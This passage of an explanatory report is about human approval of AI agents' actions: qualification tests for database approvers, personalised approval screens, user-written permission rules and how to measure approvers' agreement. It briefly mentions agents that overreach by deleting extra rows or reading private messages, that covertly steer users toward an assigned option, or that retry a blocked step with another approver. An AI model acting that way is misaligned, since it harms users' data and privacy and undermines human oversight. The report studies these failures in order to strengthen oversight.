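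The test should include kinds of failure that the approver has not practised on. *READY or Not* describes a comparable precaution for agents. Developers choose rules for human review using one set of cases, freeze those rules, and then test them on held-back cases. A billing team could practise on requests that target the wrong database, change extra rows or break a change freeze, and the test could add requests that overwrite good records with old ones. The company should report scores on practised and new failures separately. If everyone catches the practised failures but misses the new ones, the course has only taught people to recognise its own examples.

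The difficulty of test cases is harder to control than it seems. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, some silent defects were far harder to catch than others, and the researchers had not seen this difference in their pilot. A company should try out its cases on several people first and give each approver a similar mix of easy and hard ones.

Subtle test cases should still have a clear right answer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, 54 of the 125 hand-labelled agent actions are deliberately ambiguous. Ambiguous cases are useful for discussion and for checking whether approvers agree, but it would be unfair to mark someone wrong on a request that experts cannot settle even with plenty of time.

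Planted requests should also come with the kind of explanation that a real agent would write. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. They do not report how often people would have chosen it otherwise, so the agent's influence is unclear. Still, a harmful deletion with a clumsy reason would be easier to reject than one with a fluent account of the duplicate charges. Longer explanations could make approvers miss more errors, or make them reject more of everything. *Beyond Accuracy* examines this question for AI reviewers given a long record of checks, and a test with both short and long explanations could answer it for people.

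Approvers who know about a test may behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues warn that planted tests probably overstate how well people do in real life. Anthropic could hide the purpose of its study from hired testers, but a company would struggle to hide tests from its own staff for years. Telling approvers that they will be tested, but not when, would be more practical and fairer. It would be a benefit if this kept them alert, but the resulting catch rate would apply only while the tests continued. The company could also check whether approvers spend longer on planted requests than on similar real ones, which would suggest that they can tell the two apart.

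Fairness also affects the quality of the results. Hsu and colleagues call for labour protections and safeguards against using such tests to punish people. An approver who expects to lose pay for a miss has a reason to reject anything unusual, or to warn colleagues about a test they have spotted. Counting false rejections would expose excessive caution, and giving each person different cases would limit the effect of warnings.

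Even a carefully designed test might not predict behaviour at work. Hsu and colleagues list this as an open research question and say that any pass marks based on approval logs would need to be validated in the field. The most relevant evidence comes from airport screeners, whose test scores correlated with how well they detected projected images of weapons. Approving an agent's actions requires more knowledge of context than screening does, so the correlation could be weaker for approvers.

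### A worked qualification for the billing database

Suppose the company has five engineers who might approve an agent's changes to production billing records. Their qualification could have six steps. The table shows which parts have some supporting evidence and which the company would have to judge for itself.

| Step | Requirement | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry knowledge | Identify the live database, count the affected rows, trace linked refunds, and find the last tested backup and any change freeze | Better programmers caught more defects, though the groups were small | Which tasks to include, and how well to do them |
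| Practice on failures | Review sound and faulty requests on a copy of the database, with immediate feedback | Berlin students who had experienced a wrong diagnosis followed fewer later ones | How far this applies to agents, and how much practice is enough |
| Scored scenario test | Judge 30 harmful and 120 sound requests | The statistics of error rates | The pass mark, and how well the scenarios represent the job |
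| Supervised approvals | Work for four weeks with a second approver who decides separately | No direct test on agent approvals | The length of the period |
| Limited scope | Approve only changes to billing records that the company can restore | Skill at catching one type of failure did not carry over to another in Berlin | Where to draw the limits |
| Expiry and retest | Requalify after a year, with a short retest after each model change | No data on how long readiness lasts | The interval, and which changes matter |

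The entry check should be practical. The company might give an engineer two connections and ask which one leads to the live database, then ask how many rows a command would delete. It should also inspect the engineer's standing rules for any that would let the agent skip approval. Engineers who fail would learn the missing skill before going further.

In practice sessions, engineers would explain each rejection and see what a wrong approval did to the copied database. The company would reserve some failure types for the test and not use them in practice.

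To pass the scored test, the engineer could miss at most two of the 30 harmful requests and wrongly reject at most 15 of the 120 sound ones. Two misses in 30 would show with 95% confidence that the engineer's miss rate is below 20%. Someone who truly misses 5% of harmful requests would meet this standard about 81% of the time, and someone who misses 20% would meet it about 4% of the time. The limit on false rejections would stop people from passing by simply rejecting most requests, since someone who rejects one sound request in five would almost certainly exceed it.

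A 20% miss rate may seem too high for a production database, but proving a rate below 5% would take at least 59 harmful cases, or 295 requests in total if one in five were still harmful. Even the 150-request version takes seven and a half hours at three minutes per request, so the company would have to spread it over several sessions of normal work. Harmful requests would also be much more common in the test than on the job, which probably makes the test easier.

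The company might want to fail anyone who approves an irreversible deletion, much as reactor examiners can fail a candidate for one serious error. But if ten of the harmful cases were irreversible deletions, an engineer who misses 5% of them would fail about 40% of the time. It may be better not to let anyone approve such deletions through the agent.

During the supervised period, the engineer would decide on real requests, but nothing would run until an experienced colleague had made a separate decision. The company would plant five harmful requests over the four weeks. If the engineer handled about 600 requests, fewer than 1% would be planted. Five cases are too few for a precise score, but they would mainly show whether someone who did well in an exercise had stopped checking requests carefully once the work became routine.

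The qualification would then cover changes to billing records up to a set number of rows, if someone had recently restored the backup. It would not cover permissions, supplier payments or the structure of the database. The company could widen an engineer's scope after further tests on those types of request.

After that, the company could plant two harmful requests a month. An engineer who caught all 30 in the scenario test, all five in the supervised period and all 24 in the following year would have caught 59 in a row. That would support a miss rate below 5%, but only if the engineer's skill, the agent and the difficulty of the cases had all stayed much the same.

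A new model would probably break that condition. In Hsu and colleagues' examples, evidence about an agent expires after a month or after any material change, whichever comes first. Fully retesting every engineer that often would be excessive, because most of their billing knowledge stays valid. The company could instead run the new model on old repair jobs in a copy of the database, collect its mistakes, and build a retest with 10 harmful requests and 40 sound ones.

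An engineer who scored ten out of ten could still have a miss rate of about 26%, so this retest could not replace the original one. It could, however, detect a large drop in performance. With a pass mark of eight, an engineer who still missed only 5% would pass about 99% of the time, while one who now missed half would pass about 5% of the time. A second approver would have to confirm an engineer's decisions until the engineer passed. The company should run the same retest after a major change to the approval screen, because a score on one screen may not carry over to another.

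## How far interfaces can be personalised before a team stops deciding alike

A test score earned on one approval screen may not carry over to another, so a company that lets each of its five billing engineers arrange their own screen could end up with five qualifications that mean different things. A personalised interface is an approval screen or set of rules that differs between approvers, either because they chose the settings or because the software adapted to them. Team consistency is how often different approvers decide the same case the same way.

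Consistency matters because a request usually goes to whoever is free. If one engineer would reject the deletion of 1,912 rows and another would approve it, whether the 72 legitimate charges are deleted depends on who is on duty. No one appears to have tested how far interfaces can be personalised before a team's approvers start to decide differently, but research on related questions suggests which kinds of personalisation are riskiest.

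### Appearance, information and rules

The mildest kind of personalisation changes only the screen's appearance, such as text size, colours and the position of panels. The case for it is strong because someone who cannot tell red from green needs a warning signal that doesn't depend on those colours, and larger text makes it harder to misread 1,912 as 1,812. People also differ in what makes dull work bearable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests, then to design a better screen. One group added a penguin that danced or smiled when a good answer appeared, but stressed that not everyone would want one.

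Decoration such as the penguin can also turn into advice. A reviewer who sees it smile gets a verdict before reading the answer. Colour can have a similar effect. Many control rooms keep their displays mostly grey so that a red alarm stands out, and an approver who chose a red theme would lose that signal.

Other settings change the information on the screen. An engineer who reads database queries fluently may want the full command at the top, while a colleague who knows the accounts may want the customers' names and refunds. Showing both of them everything could make it harder for each to find the details they use best. But people may hide something they need. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the catch rate was 45% with a sparse prompt and about 68% with a fuller one, so two equally able approvers could differ by as much because of their settings alone.

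Personal rules determine which actions run automatically, which need approval and which the system blocks. They can save a lot of interruptions. An engineer who works all day on a disposable copy of the database has good reason to let an agent delete rows there without asking. But a rule takes effect without anyone watching, and colleagues may not know it exists. If one engineer's rules let an action run automatically and another's require approval, the two engineers have already decided differently before either sees a request.

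### What happened when people wrote their own rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested personal rules directly. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the user's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

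One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. A second group of 44 decided only on the ten actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones. The remaining 35 people began by writing a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

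The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the people who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule writers and those who saw only flagged actions was smaller, at 14.5 points, and less certain. The rule writers spent an average of 129 seconds on rules and decisions, compared with 142 seconds for decisions alone, but chance could explain the difference.

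Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group joined after random assignment had ended. Their inclusion does not explain the result, because the gap was 25.0 points among the 94 randomly assigned people.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

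When the assistant asked, people in the rules group approved 67% of overreaching actions, compared with 40% for people who decided on every action. One of the seven actions, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, was mild enough that nearly everyone approved it. Without it, the figures are 61% and 32%. Part of this gap may exist because people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts, which left more permissive people to answer. That can't explain all of it, because when the total includes actions that rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions still ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the other group.

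The experiment does not show why the people with rules approved so much. They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk. Seventeen of the 35 approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. An "ask" rule feels cautious, but its protection depends on how well the person answering the prompt judges the action.

These results show an effect on individuals. Each participant worked alone on their own imaginary day and had no colleague whose decisions they needed to match. The study did not measure agreement between participants, and it cannot be inferred from the averages. If everyone in a group approves 60% of overreaching actions, they may all approve the same ones or each approve a different set.

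The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often two people would agree on two of the actions, reading bank transactions and reading private messages. For private information, 23 people chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow", so two people picked at random from the rules group would have had the same rule about half the time. Their final outcomes would have matched about 49% of the time for each action, compared with 53% for two people who decided on every action.

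Personal rules therefore seem to have weakened protection on these actions without changing agreement much. But agreement was already not much above the 50% expected from two people tossing coins. The participants were strangers with no common policy on what the assistant could read. A trained team should start with much higher agreement, so personal rules could reduce it more.

### Screens that adapt automatically

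Some interfaces change without the user choosing anything. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant), that helps air traffic controllers with routine jobs, such as changing the code by which radar identifies an aircraft.

CODA has three modes. In manual mode, it monitors the situation and provides information. In the middle mode, it offers to take over a task and waits for the controller to approve. In the strongest mode, it takes over a task without waiting for approval, but notifies the controller and leaves a short time for a veto.

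Three scores determine the mode: traffic complexity, the number of tasks waiting, and the controller's "readiness". The system estimates readiness from physical and behavioural signs of fatigue, stress and workload. Readiness measures how much help a controller needs at that moment, and Veyrié and colleagues do not treat it as a judgement of fitness for duty. An alert controller could still be unqualified, so this kind of readiness cannot replace evidence that an approver can recognise a harmful request.

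The designers limited how CODA adapts. It may never take over a task that keeps aircraft safely apart, however tired the controller is, and it cannot enter the strongest mode without a reliable estimate of the controller's state. A score must stay beyond a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and the threshold for reducing help is lower than the one for increasing it. These two rules stop the system from switching back and forth when a score hovers around a threshold.

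The system can also log which score caused each change. Each of the three scores has one of three levels now and one of three in the near future, so there are 729 possible combinations. The system's designers condensed these into a short decision tree so that people could understand the changes. A team of approvers would face the same problem, because a colleague who wants to know why someone approved a deletion would first have to work out what the screen had shown at the time.

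Veyrié and colleagues refined the design in three workshops with controllers and students. In the last workshop, two experienced controllers said a five-second veto was "much too short" and suggested 10 or 15 seconds. They also wanted several minutes' warning before the mode changed. The paper reports no test of whether CODA improves performance or affects how consistently different controllers decide.

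An approval system could use a similar trigger to send a tired engineer fewer requests. But if it did so by letting more actions run without approval, the same command could get a careful review in the morning and none in the late afternoon. Under limits like CODA's, a production deletion would always need approval. A better response to fatigue would be to send the request to a rested colleague. The controllers similarly suggested that the system alert a supervisor.

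People who work in process industries, such as oil and gas or paper-making, also seem wary of screens that rearrange themselves. For the master's thesis *When Interfaces Adapt*, Öberg (2026) interviewed eight people from these industries, only two of whom had operator roles. Both were open to help with alarms and troubleshooting. But one said operators learn where everything is on the screen, and that changing this would slow the search for errors. The other compared a display that changes with the situation to a desktop where someone has moved the folders.

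Öberg recommends that interfaces adapt only in limited, predictable ways. The map of the process should stay where it is, and suggestions should appear in a fixed panel. The interface should explain its changes, let the operator override them, and adapt less when there is little time to react. She also argues that it should respond to the state of the process more than to individual preferences, because displays need to be consistent across operators and shifts. This is a direct argument against giving each team member a different screen, but it is untested. Six designers tried three of her six principles in a one-hour workshop, and no operator has used a working version.

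Control-room standards, as Öberg summarises them, leave open how much an individual operator may change the interface. ISO 9241-110, an international standard for interactive systems, lists both consistency and user control as principles, which conflict when two operators want different layouts. ISA-101, a standard for industrial displays, arranges screens in four levels, from an overview of the whole plant down to detailed diagnostics. This suggests a compromise in which everyone sees the same overview but can choose which details to open beneath it.

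### What a team needs to see in common

Deciding what belongs in a common overview requires some idea of what the team has to know together. Psychologists use "situation awareness" to mean a person's understanding of "what is happening now, what it means, and what may happen next" (*Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams*, 2026). An approver with good situation awareness knows that the agent is about to delete 1,912 rows, that 72 of them are legitimate charges, and that those customers' balances will be wrong tomorrow.

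Awareness is shared when team members understand the same situation in the same way. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) describes it for a person and an AI as what each of them knows and how far the two match. Among approvers, the match matters most for facts on which their decisions have to fit together. For the billing database, there are probably eight:

- which database the command would change
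- how many rows it would affect
- which linked records would change too
- when someone last tested the backup
- whether a change freeze is in force
- what the user originally asked for
- what the agent has already done
- what other approvers have decided about the same job

The last fact is easy to leave out. Suppose one engineer rejects the deletion because of the extra rows, and the agent then proposes the same command again. Without the history, a second engineer may take it for a new request and approve it. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* notes that awareness can reduce such incompatible actions, although some divergence may remain. Sharing and absorbing information also takes effort, which is a reason to keep the compulsory list short.

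Personal rules are especially bad for shared awareness because they hide whole requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose situation awareness when a system rarely needs them to intervene. An engineer who has allowed all Python commands may see only the last step of a long repair, while a colleague with stricter rules has followed every step.

Approvers can also agree about all eight facts and still decide differently. If the agent corrects its command to match only the 1,840 duplicates, one engineer might approve it, while another might reject it because they prefer a credit entry that leaves the original charge in place. Both would have read the screen correctly, but the company has never told them which practice to follow.

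Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, observed this problem over three months at a German university. Eight tutors reviewed finished conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors did not approve actions, but they too had to judge an AI's behaviour against a standard, and nobody had set one. They gave contradictory feedback and asked for common guidance. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another.

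After two months, the researchers added a page to the tutors' screen for discussing interesting conversations with colleagues, and filters that let tutors choose which conversations to review. Tutors valued both but were still unsure of the goal. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard, show people where their judgements differ and help them discuss it, but cannot set the standard. Someone with the authority to decide has to set it. In the billing case, the finance department would have to say whether anyone may delete a charge.

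An approval system would need to use the filters carefully. They made the tutors' work more interesting, and choosing among finished conversations is reasonable when there are too many to read. But if every billing engineer chose the most interesting requests, the dull ones could wait for hours and then get a hurried review.

The people in the earlier grading workshops also disagreed about their goal, although they all had the same kind of task. Some tried to check every test. Others looked for points that the AI had awarded unjustly, or concentrated on students who might fail because of an error, and some thought of starting with whatever was easiest or most fun. One said that too many points do not hurt a student. Even with identical screens, that person would presumably let generous mistakes through and correct harsh ones, while a colleague looking for unearned points would do the opposite.

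### How to measure whether approvers agree

A company can measure team consistency by having several approvers judge the same requests without seeing each other's answers. If two engineers each reject 20 of 100 requests, but only 10 of the rejections are the same, they disagree on 20 requests.

| | Second engineer rejects | Second engineer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
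| First engineer approves | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two approvers agree on 80 of the 100 requests, but they would agree on 68 on average even if each had picked their 20 rejections at random. They would both approve 64% of requests by chance (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

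κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two engineers' kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They therefore achieved little more than a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. With only 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.60, so a company should not give much weight to a small difference in kappa between two pairs.

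Kappa does not measure whether the engineers are right. Suppose 30 of the 100 requests are harmful. If the engineers rejected only harmful requests, their 10 shared rejections and 20 separate ones would cover all 30. If only the 10 shared rejections were of harmful requests, the engineers would both miss the other 20 harmful requests and would block 20 sound ones. Kappa is 0.375 in both cases. Two engineers who approved everything would agree on every request but catch none of the harmful ones. A company therefore needs to know the right answer for each test case and report agreement separately for harmful and sound requests, alongside each person's catch rate.

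Live requests are a poor source for this measurement because rejections are rare. If two approvers each reject 2 of 100 requests and have one rejection in common, their kappa is 0.49, which is moderate agreement. If they have none in common, it is −0.02, slightly worse than chance, even though they agree on 98% of requests in the first case and 96% in the second.

An engineer who judges the same request twice, a few weeks apart, may give two different answers, so some disagreement in a team does not come from differences between people. If engineers contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, the cause may be fatigue or vague criteria, and making their screens identical will probably not help much. The company can check this by repeating some cases without telling the engineers.

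It would also help to ask approvers both what a request would do and whether they would allow it. The study of user-written rules offers a hint that the first question is easier. For a separate test of the study's software, three people labelled 120 tools by what each could do, such as delete data or spend money. Their agreement was 0.88 to 0.89 on measures similar to kappa. Agreement among the participants who supervised the simulated day was near random, but they were different people doing a different task, so the contrast is only suggestive.

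A company can use the two answers together to work out what to fix. If engineers disagree about how many rows a command would delete, their screens or their skills probably differ. If they give the same number but decide differently, they need a clearer standard.

### When different mistakes are useful

Perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a second person, such as the one the EU requires for biometric matches, helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose two engineers each miss 25% of harmful requests and both must approve an action before it runs. If their mistakes are unrelated, 6.25% of harmful requests will get past both (0.25 × 0.25), compared with 25% if they always miss the same requests.

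Personalised screens could help produce this variety. An engineer who sees the query first may notice that its condition is too broad, while one who sees a list of customers may notice that some bought the product twice. Similarly, an interviewee in Öberg's study said that people starting a shift can notice a deviation that the previous shift missed.

The benefit of variety depends on how the company combines the engineers' decisions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that would run if each engineer misses 25% of them.

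| How requests reach the engineers | Same mistakes | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer decides, and a rejection is final | 25% | 25% |
| Both engineers must approve | 25% | 6.25% |
| The agent can ask the second engineer after the first rejects | 25% | 43.75% |

When a request gets only one decision, variety among approvers neither helps nor hurts on average, but it makes the outcome depend on who is on duty. If the agent can try again with someone else, variety is harmful, because only one person has to miss the problem for the request to be approved. Even an agent with no malicious intent might repeat a blocked step, and the approval system might send the new request to the next person in the queue. A company should therefore make rejections binding on the whole team before it encourages approvers to think differently from one another.

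Even when both engineers must approve, the extra mistakes caused by different screens can outweigh the benefit of variety. Suppose 12% of harmful requests would get past both engineers if their screens were identical. If different screens made their mistakes independent, each engineer could miss up to about 35% before more than 12% got past both. But mistakes are rarely independent, since some requests are hard for everyone, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst on the commands that its classifier also missed. Hiding the row count from one engineer would make the pair's errors differ more, but mostly by causing that engineer to make new ones.

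Varying how engineers reach a judgement is therefore more promising than varying the basic facts they see. Both engineers could see the same eight facts and then follow different routes, one starting with the database and the other with the accounts. They should record their decisions before talking to each other. Assigning these routes would be better than relying on personal preferences, because engineers with similar training may well choose similar screens.

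### How to look for a limit

Until someone tests a limit, a company has to set one by judgement. Appearance seems safest to leave to individuals, provided that warning colours keep their meaning and nothing on the screen hints at the answer. Approvers could add information but not remove the facts everyone sees. The team should set the rules together, and individuals should be able to make them stricter but not looser. Changing "never" to "ask" would count as loosening a rule, even though "ask" sounds careful.

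Requiring everyone to see the common facts would also reduce testing. If engineers could hide whatever they liked, the company might need to retest them after each change. A short check would probably be enough if they could only rearrange or add details, though nobody has confirmed this.

An experiment could replace some of this judgement with evidence. Participants should be engineers who have passed the same qualification, because untrained people may disagree for too many reasons besides the interface. Researchers would randomly assign the engineers to five groups.

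| Group | What each engineer may change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing |
| 2 | Colours, text size and position of panels |
| 3 | The same, and hide up to two of the eight common facts |
| 4 | The same, and hide up to four of the eight common facts |
| 5 | Colours, text size and position of panels, and the rules for when the agent must ask |

Every participant would handle the same 120 requests over several days, in random order and among other work. Thirty would be harmful, and each would come with a believable history. Groups 1 to 4 would have steadily more freedom to change the screen, so comparing them could show where performance begins to fall. Group 5 would show the effect of personal rules separately.

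The researchers would record whether each action ran, regardless of whether an engineer or a rule allowed it. Comparing only requests that both engineers saw would leave out the biggest differences in group 5, where one engineer's rule might allow an action that another engineer had to review. For every pair within a group, the researchers would calculate how often the two engineers agreed on harmful and sound requests, and the share of harmful requests that both let through. They would need that share because a group might agree less often but also share fewer mistakes.

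People who choose a sparse screen may be less careful to begin with. To test this, half the engineers in groups 2 to 5 could receive settings that someone else in their group had chosen. If they did as badly as the people who chose those settings, the screen would be the likely cause.

The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. The study of user-written rules set no such margin for necessary actions, so its results could not show that these were completed equally well under all three designs. A reasonable limit might be the greatest freedom at which both the catch rate and agreement on harmful requests are less than 10 percentage points below those of group 1. If individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, about 35 engineers per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a 10-point fall in the catch rate when there is no real difference.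 Ruling out a five-point fall would take about 140 per group. The number of engineers needed to measure agreement would have to be estimated from a pilot, since the same engineer appears in many pairs.

A second round three months later would be worthwhile, because changes to settings accumulate. An engineer might hide one panel during a busy week, allow one type of command the next, and never reverse either change. Team members who decided alike on the first day could gradually start to decide differently without anyone intending it.
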